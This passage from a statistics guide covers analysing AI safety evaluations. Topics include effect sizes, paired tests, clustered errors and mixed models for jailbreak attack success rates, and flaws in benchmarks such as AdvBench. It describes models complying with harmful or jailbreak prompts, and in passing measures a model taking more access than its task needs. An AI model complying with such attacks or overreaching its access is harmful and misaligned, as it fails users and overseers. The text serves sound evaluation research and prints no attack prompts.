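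By these standards the difference between A and B is small on both scales, although A complies twice as often. The interval for h, from 0.02 to 0.80, runs from below "small" to the threshold for "large". Evaluators would do better to drop the labels and specify in advance what difference in success rates would change a decision.

### When V is worth reporting

V is most useful when there are many groups. Comparing each pair of Erdem's four models on all four outcomes takes 24 values of h, whereas V would need only one per outcome. For breaking into all three services, where the models succeeded in 61, 25, 85 and 56 of 100 runs each, V is 0.43. To find out whether success varies more between models or between types of attack, an evaluator can calculate V for each and compare them, without choosing a reference model.

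Ben-Shachar and colleagues also prefer measures like V because they run from 0 to 1 and read like a correlation. They find odds ratios and risk ratios harder to interpret because these are unbounded. This argument is weaker for attack success rates than for survey answers or personality types, because most readers understand "twice as often" but would make little of a correlation of 0.20 between a model's identity and its compliance.

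The stronger objection to V is that safety decisions seldom depend on overall association. Someone choosing among models A to D needs to know which one complies least and by how much. The four rates with their intervals show this in only four lines. V can go next to the overall chi-squared test, but it shouldn't replace the rates.

### Why V comes out too high in small samples

V can't be negative, so chance can't cancel out around zero. Even if all the models have the same true rate, their observed rates will differ a little, and V will be above zero. When the true rates are equal, chi-squared averages about (r − 1)(c − 1), so

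average V² ≈ (r − 1)(c − 1) / (N × min(r − 1, c − 1))

With six equally safe models and 20 prompts each, the expected value of V² is about 5/120, or 0.042, which gives a V of about 0.20. Chance alone would typically produce the same V as we found for A and B. With 200 prompts per model, V would be about 0.06. Comparing V across evaluations of different sizes can therefore make the smallest evaluation appear to have found the biggest differences.

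Bergsma, in *A bias-correction for Cramér's and Tschuprow's*, published in 2013, proposed a correction. It subtracts the part of chi-squared/N that we would expect from chance, and slightly reduces the dimensions of the table to match:

1. Calculate φ² = chi-squared/N.
2. Subtract (r − 1)(c − 1)/(N − 1). If the result is negative, replace it with zero.
3. Calculate the adjusted number of rows, r − (r − 1)²/(N − 1), and the adjusted number of columns, c − (c − 1)²/(N − 1).
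4. Subtract 1 from each adjusted number and take the smaller result.
5. Divide the result of step 2 by the result of step 4 and take the square root.

For A and B, φ² is 0.0411. Subtracting the part expected by chance, 1/99 or 0.0101, leaves 0.0310. The adjusted numbers of rows and columns are both 2 − 1/99 = 1.990. Subtracting 1 from this gives 0.990, so the corrected V is √(0.0310/0.990), or 0.18.

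For models A to D, φ² is 0.0390 and the part expected by chance is 3/199, or 0.0151, so the corrected V is 0.15. The two comparisons had the same V before the correction, but chance accounted for more of it in the four-model comparison.

In Bergsma's simulations, the corrected V was more accurate than the ordinary one for tables larger than two by two, especially for large tables and small samples. For two-by-two tables, the two were about equally accurate. So the correction is optional when comparing A and B but a good idea when comparing all four models.

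True success rates can differ substantially even when the corrected V is exactly zero. B and D, with 9 and 7 successes, have a corrected V of zero because their φ² of 0.003 is smaller than the value expected by chance, but the 95% interval for their risk difference runs from about −10 to +18 percentage points.

### An interval for V

The usual method for putting an interval around V relies on the noncentral chi-squared distribution, which chi-squared approximately follows when the true rates differ. This distribution has an extra parameter, λ, which is zero if the null hypothesis is true and grows with both the true difference and the number of prompts. For a two-sided 95% interval, the steps are:

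1. Find the λ for which a statistic at least as large as the observed one would have a probability of 2.5%. This is the lower limit. If even λ = 0 gives a higher probability, the lower limit is zero.
2. Find the λ for which a statistic no larger than the observed one would have a probability of 2.5%. This is the upper limit.
3. Convert both limits to V with √(λ / (N × min(r − 1, c − 1))).

For A and B, the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.40. It includes zero even though the p-value is 0.043, because the interval leaves 2.5% at each end while the chi-squared test puts the whole 5% in the upper tail. A 90% interval leaves 5% at each end, so it matches the test at the 0.05 level. It runs from 0.03 to 0.37.

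Ben-Shachar and colleagues' effectsize package for R deals with this mismatch by giving a one-sided interval by default. For the uncorrected V of A and B, that interval runs from 0.03 to 1.00. The upper limit is the top of the scale and does not mean that the data are compatible with complete association. Readers who don't know this will think the estimate is far less precise than it is, so an evaluator should set the software to give a two-sided interval. According to the package's documentation, anyone who wants to claim there is no effect must first decide which values are close enough to zero to be negligible.

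### Three models and a V of 1.00

A very high V does not guarantee that the result extends beyond the prompts tested. In *Adaptive Capitulation*, Lee (2026) tested how three commercial models respond to a distressed user who hopes that some outside change will earn other people's respect. She wrote three short conversations that open with the same two messages, in which the user describes a terrible day and feels dismissed as past their prime at thirty. In the third message, the user asks for a luxury item that would impress people, places to meet someone famous, or help losing weight, possibly with appetite suppressants and cosmetic surgery.

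Lee sent each conversation to each model 100 times at temperature 0. Two coders each labelled whether every answer supported the request, for instance by recommending handbags, and they agreed on 97% of the answers. The table shows how many of the 100 answers supported the request.

| Request | Claude 4.6 | GPT 5.4 | Grok 4.1 | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luxury item | 0 | 74 | 98 | 0.84 |
| Famous partner | 0 | 100 | 98 | 0.99 |
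| Weight loss | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |

The largest of the three p-values is below 10⁻⁴⁶, so the difference between Claude and the other two models is beyond reasonable doubt for these three conversations and the model versions that ran in March 2026. Bergsma's correction barely changes the effect sizes, lowering 0.843 to 0.841, because chance inflates them very little in a sample of 300 answers.

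Lee goes further in concluding that Claude "operates under a categorically distinct response policy". The effect sizes can't support this on their own, because each V comes from a single conversation. In six of the nine cells, all 100 answers received the same label, so repeating the conversation adds almost no evidence about how the model would answer a different one.

Repeating a single conversation can make equally safe models look very different. Suppose three models each comply with half of all conversations of this kind, independently of one another, and each always gives the same answer to the same conversation. If one conversation is picked at random and sent to each model 100 times, there is a one-in-four chance that all three models comply or all three decline. In the other three-quarters of cases, one model differs from the other two, and the test gives a chi-squared of 300, a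 V of 1.00 and a p-value below 10⁻⁶⁵, which is the most extreme result it allows.

The better evidence for Lee's conclusion is that Claude was the least compliant model on all three conversations. But if a coin toss decided whether Claude or GPT complied more with each conversation, one of them would be more compliant on all three a quarter of the time. The conversations also share two of their three messages, so they are less informative than three unrelated ones would be.

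The effect size can depend a lot on the conversation. Between GPT and Grok, V was 0.35 for the luxury item (p < 0.000001) and 0.10 for the famous partner (p = 0.50). It was undefined for weight loss because both models always complied. Someone who tested only the weight-loss conversation would therefore have missed the clear difference between the models in the luxury-item conversation.

The famous-partner comparison also shows the trouble with zero cells. GPT complied in all 100 trials and Grok in 98 of 100, a risk difference of two percentage points. The Haldane-Anscombe correction gives an odds ratio of 5.10, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 108, so the odds ratio looks large but is very imprecise.

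Lee could instead have collected 900 answers by sending 300 different conversations to each model once. V would probably have been lower, but it would have described how the models respond to this kind of user, which is the subject of her conclusion.

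## When models share prompts or answer them repeatedly

So far, models A to D have each had their own random draw of 50 prompts and answered every prompt once. Most benchmarks instead give every model the same prompts, and some evaluators collect several answers to each, as Lee did with her three conversations. Both practices break the chi-squared test's assumption that observations are independent. Sharing prompts usually makes the test less likely to detect a real difference, while counting repeated answers as separate observations can make weak evidence look overwhelming.

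### Only the disagreements count

Suppose A and B answer the same 50 prompts, once each. An attack can then succeed on both models, only on A, only on B, or on neither. A's total is "both" plus "only A" and B's is "both" plus "only B", so

A's successes − B's successes = only A − only B

McNemar's test, published in 1947, uses only the prompts on which the models disagree, meaning the attack succeeds on just one of them. If the true success rates are equal, that one is as likely to be A as B. The p-value is therefore the probability that the same number of fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as these prompts did.

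Here are two ways in which A could have 18 successes and B 9. In the first, the models mostly comply with the same prompts:

| First case | B: success | B: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: success | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| A: failure | 1 | 31 | 32 |
| Total | 9 | 41 | 50 |

In the second, they mostly comply with different ones:

| Second case | B: success | B: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: success | 3 | 15 | 18 |
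| A: failure | 6 | 26 | 32 |
| Total | 9 | 41 | 50 |

In the first case the models disagree on 11 prompts, which split 10 to 1. Of the 2,048 possible sequences of 11 coin tosses, 12 have at least 10 heads. Doubling 12/2,048 to cover both directions gives an exact p-value of 0.012. In the second case the models disagree on 21 prompts, which split 15 to 6, and the same calculation gives a p-value of 0.078.

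The gap is nine successes in both cases, but it is more likely to arise by chance in the second. If the models are equally safe, the gap's standard deviation is the square root of the number of disagreements. That is 3.3 for 11 disagreements and 4.6 for 21, so a gap of nine is 2.7 standard deviations from zero in the first case and 2.0 in the second.

If A's and B's successes were independent, we would expect about 3 prompts (18 × 9/50) to succeed on both models. The second case has exactly 3, so sharing the prompts didn't help there, and the p-value is close to the 0.070 from Fisher's test. The first case has 8. With the same two totals, the exact p-value can range from 0.004, if A complies with every prompt B complies with, to 0.12, if no prompt succeeds on both. Readers can't calculate the p-value from published totals, so evaluators should publish the label for every prompt.

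For larger samples there is an approximate version:

McNemar's chi-squared = (only A − only B)² / (only A + only B)

The test statistic has one degree of freedom. It is 7.36 in the first case (p = 0.007) and 3.86 in the second (p = 0.0495). The second p-value is just below the usual cut-off of 0.05, but the exact p-value is well above it. As with Pearson's and Fisher's tests, the evaluation plan should specify in advance which version of the test to use.

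Prompts on which both models give the same result affect the size of the difference but not the p-value. If 10 attacks succeed only against the first model and 1 succeeds only against the second, the p-value is the same whether the set contains 50 prompts or 5,000, but the risk difference is 18 percentage points with 50 prompts and 0.18 points with 5,000.

### Cochran's Q for more than two models

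In 1950 Cochran, who also gave the rule for small expected counts, extended McNemar's test to any number of models. Let k be the number of models, Tⱼ the number of successes on model j, T̄ the average of these totals, and Lᵢ the number of models that comply with prompt i. Then

Q = k(k − 1) × Σ(Tⱼ − T̄)² / ΣLᵢ(k − Lᵢ)

The numerator of Cochran's Q measures how far apart the models' totals are. The denominator is a sum over prompts, and a prompt that succeeds on every model or on none adds zero to it. With two models, Q equals McNemar's chi-squared statistic.

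Suppose that, of the 50 prompts, 4 succeed on all four models, 4 on three of them, 5 on two, 8 on one and 29 on none. These counts are compatible with the models' totals of 18, 9, 12 and 7. The numerator is 12 × 69 = 828 and the denominator is 4 × 3 + 5 × 4 + 8 × 3 = 56, so Q is 14.8. With k − 1 = 3 degrees of freedom, the p-value is 0.002, whereas Pearson's test gave 0.051 for the same totals.

A significant Q, like a significant result from Pearson's test on four models, doesn't show which models differ. To find out, an evaluator can run McNemar's test on each pair and apply Holm's correction. If A complies with 12 prompts that D doesn't, and D complies with 1 that A doesn't, which also fits these numbers, the exact p-value for the pair is 0.003, or 0.021 after correction. When the models had separate prompts, the corrected p-value for A and D was 0.066.

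### Fifty prompts with ten answers each

Suppose that A and B have separate prompts again but answer each of their 50 prompts ten times. A complies in 180 of 500 answers and B in 90 of 500. A chi-squared test on these counts gives a statistic of 41.1 and a p-value of about one in ten billion. But the ten answers to a prompt are not independent, so the test overstates the evidence that the models differ.

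Suppose each label has variance v and any two labels for the same prompt have a correlation of ρ (rho). The variance of the sum of m labels consists of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, so

variance of the sum = mv + m(m − 1)ρv = mv × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in brackets, called the design effect in survey statistics, is the amount by which the correlation multiplies the variance. With ten answers per prompt and a ρ of 0.5, it is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 500 answers carry as much information as about 91 independent ones. The chi-squared statistic falls from 41.1 to about 7.5 (p = 0.006). If ρ were 1, it would fall to 4.11, its value with a single answer per prompt.

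In Wang's terms, ρ is the data variance divided by the total variance. It is 1 for the version of A whose answers never vary and 0 for the version in which every prompt has the same 36% chance. However many times each prompt is repeated, 50 prompts are worth at most 50/ρ independent answers. With a ρ of 0.5, that limit is 100, and ten answers per prompt are already worth about 91.

Running the evaluation twice gives a rough estimate of ρ:

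share of prompts whose label changes ≈ 2 × rate × (1 − rate) × (1 − ρ)

If 6 of A's 50 labels changed on the second run, ρ would be 1 − 0.12/0.46, or about 0.74.

### How much results move on repetition

Larsen's experiments on small open models showed that individual labels change between runs. Kaplan cites an earlier comparison of versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which results from the same version differed on 2.8% and 7.0% of repeats. These rates may not apply to harmful requests or current models.

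Kaplan also measured overall rates on 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether a model takes more access than its task needs, with six paraphrases of each question. Two samples from the same model typically gave rates about 3 percentage points apart. Rates for the same model on different server instances also varied by up to about 3 points. A reported change of 2 or 3 points on a set of this size could easily be noise.

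### Treating the prompt as the unit

The simplest remedy for repeated answers is to average them. For each prompt, the evaluator calculates the share of the ten answers that comply, then analyses the 50 shares as 50 observations. Ten answers that all agree then count as one, and the standard error reflects any precision gained by averaging answers that vary.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this and warns that a standard error calculated from all the separate answers is wrong. Miller works at Anthropic. His paper brought the standard formulas for clustered and paired data into language model evaluation, and Wang and Kaplan both build on it.

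A cluster can also be a group of different prompts, such as paraphrases of one request or its translations into several languages. Clustered standard errors handle both kinds, even if the clusters differ in size. Take each label's deviation from the overall rate, sum the deviations within each cluster, and square the sums:

clustered standard error = (1/n) × √(sum over clusters of (sum of deviations in the cluster)²)

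Here n is the number of labels. The squared sum is large when the labels in a cluster agree, because their deviations have the same sign. If the labels are unrelated, positive and negative deviations partly cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. When every prompt has the same number of answers, the formula gives nearly the same result as averaging.

The adjustment can be large. Miller calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three capability benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was about three times the ordinary one. It was 1.9 times as large on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions in ten languages, but only 1.1 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test. The MGSM ratio implies a ρ of about 0.28 between translations of the same question. Harmful requests may not behave like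 these benchmark questions, so evaluators need to estimate the correlation from their own data. Bowyer and colleagues' simulations showed that the formula is unreliable when there are few clusters.

The bootstrap also works if the evaluator resamples whole prompts, with all their answers, instead of single answers. The evaluator calculates the gap between the models' attack success rates in each of several thousand resamples, and the middle 95% of those gaps is the confidence interval. Kaplan resamples whole questions, each with all its paraphrases, 10,000 times.

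His repeated samples of unchanged models provide a check on this method. We would expect the 95% interval to wrongly exclude zero in about two of 40 pairs of samples. It did so twice for self-interest and once for acceptance of human oversight, which is close to that rate, and never for harmful requests. The check covers noise in the answers, but not whether 30 questions represent a wider population.

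### Shuffling answers or swapping whole prompts

A permutation test needs no formula for the standard error, but its null hypothesis depends on what is shuffled. If A and B each gave ten answers to every shared prompt, a within-prompt permutation pools the 20 answers to a prompt and randomly assigns ten to each model. The evaluator does this for every prompt, recalculates the gap in success rates, and repeats the process several thousand times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the observed one. The null hypothesis here is that the two models have the same chance of complying with each of these particular prompts.

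For a claim about the prompt population, the evaluator should toss a coin for each prompt to decide whether to swap the two models' full sets of ten answers. With one answer per prompt, this is exactly McNemar's test, because swapping two equal labels changes nothing.

The two versions can give very different results. Suppose models C and D share 50 prompts, and each gives the same answer every time it gets a prompt. C alone complies with seven prompts, D alone with two, and both with five. With ten answers per prompt, C has 120 successes and D has 70. Shuffling single answers within prompts gives gaps with a standard deviation of about 7, so chance would almost never produce the actual gap of 50. Swapping the models' whole sets of answers to a prompt gives a p-value of 0.18, the same as McNemar's test on one answer per prompt. C certainly complies more often with these 50 prompts, but a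 seven-to-two split is too little evidence that it does so in general.

### Pairing and averaging together

When two models share prompts, the evaluator can subtract B's result from A's on each prompt and analyse the differences. Miller gives the standard error of the average difference in terms of the two models' separate errors and r, the correlation between their results across prompts:

paired standard error = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

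In the first McNemar table r is 0.52. The standard error of the gap is then 6.2 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from 6 to 30 points. In the second table r is about −0.03, the standard error is 8.9 points and the interval runs from 1 to 35. The unpaired standard error is 8.8 points in both cases. (Miller's own illustration, with a correlation of 0.5 and equal variances, puts the reduction in variance at a third, but his formula gives a half.)

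If related prompts form clusters, the clustered formula still works if these differences replace the single labels. A negative r would make the paired error larger than the unpaired one, as could happen if two developers had each blocked the attacks that the other had missed.

Real models seem closer to the first table than to the second, at least on tests of ability. Wang compared many pairs of models with similar scores and found that pairing usually cuts the variance of the difference by about half, to roughly the variance of a single model's results. All his data come from tests with right and wrong answers. Refusals may correlate less across developers, because each developer decides what its models should refuse.

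Pairing removes only the noise that the models share, which comes from the choice of prompts. The random variation in answers is separate for each model, and averaging over repeated answers reduces it. The table below shows the smallest gap that would reach significance at 0.05 with each approach. The middle column assumes averaging over ten answers, a ρ of 0.5 for both A and B, and a correlation of 0.8 between the two models' underlying chances of complying with each prompt. The last column gives Wang's figures for typical pairs of models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

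| Analysis | A and B, 50 prompts | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 17 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged | 13 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer | 13 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged | 7 points | 2 to 4 points |

Kaplan credits Wang with showing that paired analysis can be several times more powerful. On HumanEval, though, pairing alone lowers the smallest detectable gap only from 11 points to 8. The large improvement also requires averaging over repeated answers.

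Lowering the temperature makes answers more consistent but is a poor substitute for averaging repeated answers. Miller imagines a true-or-false test on which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions. At temperature 0, chances below 50% become 0% and those above 50% become 100%. The prediction variance disappears, but the data variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated answers cannot reduce it. When the chances are skewed toward one end, lowering the temperature also shifts the average score, from 67% to 75% in his second example. An evaluator should therefore lower the temperature only to study the model at that setting.

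### What mixed models add and assume

Averages and clustered errors become awkward when an evaluation has several layers, with answers within prompts, prompts within harm categories, and several models that answer everything. A mixed model describes all the layers in one equation. In its simplest form,

log odds that a model complies with a prompt = model's level + prompt's level

The analysis estimates the model's level as a number. It treats the prompt's level as a random effect, which means it treats the prompts as draws from a population and estimates how much that population varies.

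Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present a Bayesian version with software, developed at the UK AI Security Institute. They consider error bars and t-tests a starting point, but object that these methods rely on large samples and usually require averaging over some of the layers. Their models use partial pooling, which pulls each group's estimate towards the others, most strongly where data are scarce. If four out of five attacks succeed in one harm category and the rate elsewhere is 20%, the partially pooled estimate for that category would lie between 20% and 80%. Luettgau and colleagues say that partial pooling keeps estimates stable with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation.

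This approach requires the analyst to choose prior distributions and check that the fitting algorithm has converged. With very little data, the priors can noticeably influence the estimates. Partial pooling makes extreme estimates less extreme, but it does not guarantee a particular false positive rate. Anyone who has promised a 5% family-wise error rate therefore still needs to correct for multiple comparisons, although Luettgau and colleagues say that fitting one model to all the data makes such corrections unnecessary.

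NIST applied mixed models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. The estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to simple averages, often with narrower intervals. Mixed models also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The language models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one with logical arguments to check. Compared with the logic problems, the table problems differed more from each other, and repeated answers to the same problem were more consistent. A high ρ describes this pattern, so repeated answers would add less information on the table problems.

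The narrower intervals depend on assumptions that a per-prompt average doesn't need:

- The prompts' levels follow a particular distribution, usually a normal curve. This is doubtful for a set in which most attacks never succeed and a few nearly always do.
- Answers are independent of each other once we know the model and the prompt. A server fault that cuts short a whole batch of answers would violate this.
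- The levels add up, so that a prompt that raises A's odds of complying also raises B's by the same factor.

The last assumption matters most for comparing models. If some prompts work only on A and others only on B, the simple equation treats this pattern as random variation between answers. With many repeated answers, the interval for the gap between the models is then too narrow for claims about new prompts. Adding a term for each combination of model and prompt solves this, but estimating that term well requires repeated answers. NIST notes that mixed models also offer some ways to check their assumptions, and an evaluator who reports a mixed model should include those checks.

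### Judges and settings as clusters

Labels from one judge share that judge's biases, and results from one prompt template share the effects of its wording. Adding more prompts doesn't reduce either source of error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses a mixed model to estimate how much each source contributes. For the safety benchmark AILuminate, Messing had three judges repeatedly label 141 answers from four language models, varying the wording of the judges' instructions and the temperature.

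The choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance of the overall rate, and disagreements between judges about particular answers accounted for another 17%. The wording of the instructions, averaged over judges, and asking the same judge again each contributed less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of a single pass. Running all the combinations in the experiment would cost 120 times as much and cut the standard error by only another 5%.

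Kaplan says Messing concluded that standard errors are 40% to 60% too small in typical evaluations. Messing's abstract gives a range of 53% to 70%, and only for two applications, one on safety and one on political ideology. The corrected standard errors in those two applications are about two to three times the usual ones.

These figures describe a single rate and allow for the possibility that another evaluator would use other judges. They don't mean that the standard error of every gap between two models should double or triple, because much of a judge's leniency cancels in the gap if the same judge scores both models. Messing acknowledges that his analysis does not yet capture differences in how a judge treats the two models.

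Error bars calculated only from repeated runs on the same tasks give a lower bound on the uncertainty of any claim beyond those tasks. Messing reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of 89 command-line tasks. The published intervals did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. Once he allowed for the choice of tasks and of the software around each model, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. He also points to the system cards, or safety documents, that accompany OpenAI's models. OpenAI calculates the intervals in them by resampling attempts at each problem, and acknowledges that they can be too narrow.

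### Are 1,050 pairs independent?

*EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows both the value of paired tests and the trouble with pooling them. The study tested protective software for AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as file systems or payment services. An automated search built a separate version of the software for each of the 15 combinations of five models and three domains. In each combination, the same 70 attack tasks ran once without the software and once with it. The paper reports Wilson intervals for the success rates and exact McNemar tests for the changes.

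Attacks succeeded significantly less often with the software in 13 of the 15 combinations. The two exceptions were Claude Sonnet 4.6 in finance and in telecoms, where at most two of the 70 attacks had succeeded without the software. For GLM-5 in finance, the success rate fell from 21% to 10%. The Wilson intervals overlap, and an ordinary chi-squared test on the totals would give a p-value of 0.063. But the software stopped ten attacks that had succeeded without it and let through two that had failed, for which McNemar's test gives 0.039. Li and colleagues did not correct for running 15 tests. With Holm's correction, 11 of the 13 results remain significant, but the result for GLM-5 in finance does not.

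They also pooled all 1,050 pairs of outcomes. The software stopped 385 attacks that had succeeded and let through 11 that had failed, which gives a McNemar statistic of 351 and a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁷⁸. That p-value assumes 1,050 independent pairs, but the data consist of 210 tasks, each tested on five models. A task that the software blocks easily for one model is probably easier to block for the others too.

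The dependence between models hardly matters here. Even if all five models had always given the same result on a task, the design effect would be 5 and the statistic would still be about 70, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵.

The tasks in each combination also share one version of the software, produced by one run of the search. Li and colleagues say their tests do not capture the randomness of the search or of the models' answers. Counting each combination as a single observation roughly allows for this. The success rate fell in 14 combinations and stayed the same in one. Leaving out the unchanged one, the probability that a fair coin would land the same way 14 times out of 14 is about 0.0001.

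For a claim about untested models, the relevant number of observations is closer to five. The overall success rate fell for all five models tested, but a two-sided sign test on that result gives a p-value of 0.06.

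## What hand-picked prompt sets do to a test

The tests so far generalise from 50 prompts to a population of prompts by assuming that the evaluator drew the 50 at random. Evaluators almost never do. No complete list of harmful requests exists, so they write prompts themselves, have a model generate them, or use a curated subset, chosen by a person or a filter. The chi-squared test returns a p-value however the prompts were chosen.

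### What the p-value can mean

In *Can p-values be meaningfully interpreted without random sampling?*, Hirschauer, Grüner and colleagues (2020) mostly answer no. A p-value describes what would happen if someone repeated a random process many times. If no such process produced the sample, they call the p-value "essentially uninterpretable", unless the departures from random sampling are demonstrably harmless or the analyst has corrected for them. *Caveats for using statistical significance tests in research assessments* (2011) objects to the common workaround of treating easily obtained data as a random draw from some large, poorly defined population.

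An evaluator with a hand-picked set can defend a p-value by treating the set as fixed, so that chance comes only from the models' answers. McNemar's test works here without a random draw because, if the models are equally safe, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either one, provided that nobody chose the prompts by looking at the answers under test. The p-value of 0.012 for a split of 10 to 1 is therefore evidence that A and B behave differently on these 50 prompts, but it gives no information about other prompts.

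An evaluator with 100 hand-picked prompts can also introduce randomness by assigning 50 prompts to each model at random, much as a medical trial assigns volunteers to treatments. The evaluator can then use Pearson's or Boschloo's test, but the conclusion still covers only those 100 prompts.

To generalize from hand-picked prompts to a stated population, the evaluator has to assume that they are exchangeable with the prompts in that population, meaning that whether a prompt was picked gives no information about how the models will respond to it. Under that assumption, p-values and confidence intervals apply to the population as they would after a random draw. The evaluator can't confirm the assumption from the counts and has to argue for it from how the prompts were found and which ones were left out.

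*Quantitative Models of Discounting* (2024) quotes a milder rule from a statistics textbook, that data can support claims about a larger group if they are representative with regard to the question of interest. Suppose a curator prefers bluntly worded requests, and this lowers the attack success rate against both models by 10 points. Both rates are then too low for the population, but the difference between them is still correct. If one developer has specifically trained its model to refuse blunt requests, the difference is wrong too.

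*To Aid Scientific Inference, Emphasize Unconditional Compatibility Descriptions of Statistics* (2019) recommends reading a p-value as a test of every assumption at once. Here, those assumptions include that the prompts were drawn at random and that the attack success rates are equal. This seems the safest reading for a curated subset, although it supports a much weaker claim than most evaluators want to make.

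Choosing prompts at random is an easy partial solution. AdvBench, a widely used set, has 520 harmful prompts. An evaluator who can run only 50 can choose them at random, and the result then supports a claim about all 520. Hirschauer and colleagues also give a correction for samples that make up a noticeable part of the population. It multiplies the standard error by √(1 − n/N), which here is √(1 − 50/520), or 0.95.

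### Where the well-known sets came from

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) describes how AdvBench was made. The researchers wrote 50 harmful instructions, then repeatedly showed an uncensored language model five of them and asked it for ten more. The resulting prompts are a sample of what that model tends to write after reading those examples, which may not be close to what attackers ask for.

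Later sets were designed to improve on AdvBench. *TwinBreak* (2025) describes HarmBench as a refinement of AdvBench with better prompts and fewer redundant ones, and uses a version with 200 prompts. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful prompts, some new and some from earlier sets, and pairs each with a harmless prompt on a similar topic, which helps reveal models that refuse because of a single word such as "kill". StrongREJECT has 313 prompts, which were chosen to avoid repetitive and unanswerable requests. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that StrongREJECT's creators first compiled the usage rules of several developers, so that the prompts would ask for things that most of those developers prohibit.

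None of these prompt sets is a random sample of real attacks. They also aren't independent of each other, because several later sets reuse or adapt prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench. If model A complies more often than model B on three of them, that is weaker evidence than the same result on three independent sets.

Researchers then cut the sets down further. Beyer and colleagues list evaluations with 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts. The usual reasons are to save computing time, concentrate on harder examples or remove poor prompts, but many papers barely document which prompts they kept or why. *Graph of Attacks* (2025) does explain its choice. It uses 50 AdvBench prompts that two earlier attack papers had used, because the full set contains duplicates and takes more computing time. Reusing a subset makes results easier to compare across papers, but those papers then all share the same selection.

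Picking the "hard" prompts by eye may not work. When NIST estimated how difficult the science questions in GPQA-Diamond were for 22 language models, the estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. The same could well be true of harmful prompts, since a particular model may answer a request that a person would consider obviously dangerous.

### Harmful prompts that are not harmful

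Chouldechova and colleagues' repeated-sampling experiment used the 160 prompts from Chu and colleagues' comparison of jailbreaks, ten for each of 16 categories of prohibited use. Without any jailbreak, between 31% and 52% of the prompts succeeded, depending on the model, and in categories such as adult content the rate could reach 80% to 94%. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that answering many of them would not violate the developers' policies on any reasonable reading. One is a request for tips on using adult dating apps, and another is a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work.

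They checked the ten political prompts against the OpenAI usage policy that probably applied at the time. They classed one as a clear violation if the model complied, seven as borderline and two as clearly not violations. Many of the prompts ask whether the model can do something prohibited, such as writing campaign scripts, without quite asking it to. Llama 3 refused the one clear violation. Chu and colleagues' attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time in the political category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and they presented this as a striking failure to enforce OpenAI's policy. That conclusion depends heavily on how one interprets the policy, because seven of the ten prompts are borderline.

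Harmless prompts can even reverse which model looks safer. Suppose 30 of 100 prompts are harmless. One model answers all 30 and complies with 5 of the 70 harmful ones, for an attack success rate of 35%. A second model is so cautious that it answers only 15 of the harmless prompts, but it complies with 10 of the harmful ones, for a rate of 25%. The second model looks safer although it complies with twice as many harmful requests.

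Other prompts are impossible to fulfil. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that AdvBench includes a request for a music video promoting gun violence, which a text model can't make. Such prompts pull both models' rates towards zero, unless a judge accepts a script for the video as a success. Beyer and colleagues add a third kind, questions about drugs that are illegal only in some countries, which the developer may have intended the model to answer.

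### Near-duplicates and template families

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* also reports that AdvBench contains several dozen requests equivalent to asking how to build a bomb. If a model refuses one of these, it will probably refuse the others, so together they provide much less evidence than several dozen independent prompts would.

If all the prompts in a family always get the same result, and different families are independent, the effective number of prompts is

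n² / (sum of the squared family sizes)

If "several dozen" means 36 and the other 484 AdvBench prompts are all distinct, the effective number of prompts is 520²/(36² + 484), or about 152. One large family removes more than two-thirds of the information, because a single fact about the model determines all 36 results. In practice, results within a family don't agree perfectly, which would make the loss smaller, but AdvBench also has many other families, which would make it larger.

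Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, measured the duplication by calculating a similarity score for every pair of prompts and counting a prompt as duplicated if its score with at least one other prompt reached a threshold. More than 45% of AdvBench was duplicated at a threshold of 0.95, and more than 11% at 0.99. At 0.85, about 89% of AdvBench was duplicated, compared with just over 6% of an equally large sample from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. HarmBench had much less duplication, with 16% at 0.85, compared with 3.5% for its GSM8K sample.

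Golchin and Wetter work at Labelbox, a data company with an interest in showing that existing datasets are poor. Format may also explain part of the contrast with GSM8K. AdvBench prompts are short commands that often begin alike, whereas GSM8K problems are short stories, and a similarity score can reflect wording as well as intent. The figures for near-exact copies are harder to explain in these ways.

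The remedy is to treat the family as a cluster, either by averaging the results within each family or by keeping one randomly chosen member. This matters for paired tests too. If six of the ten prompts that succeeded only on A in the 10-to-1 split were rewordings of one request, they should count as one prompt. The split would then be 5 to 1, and the p-value would rise from 0.012 to 0.22.

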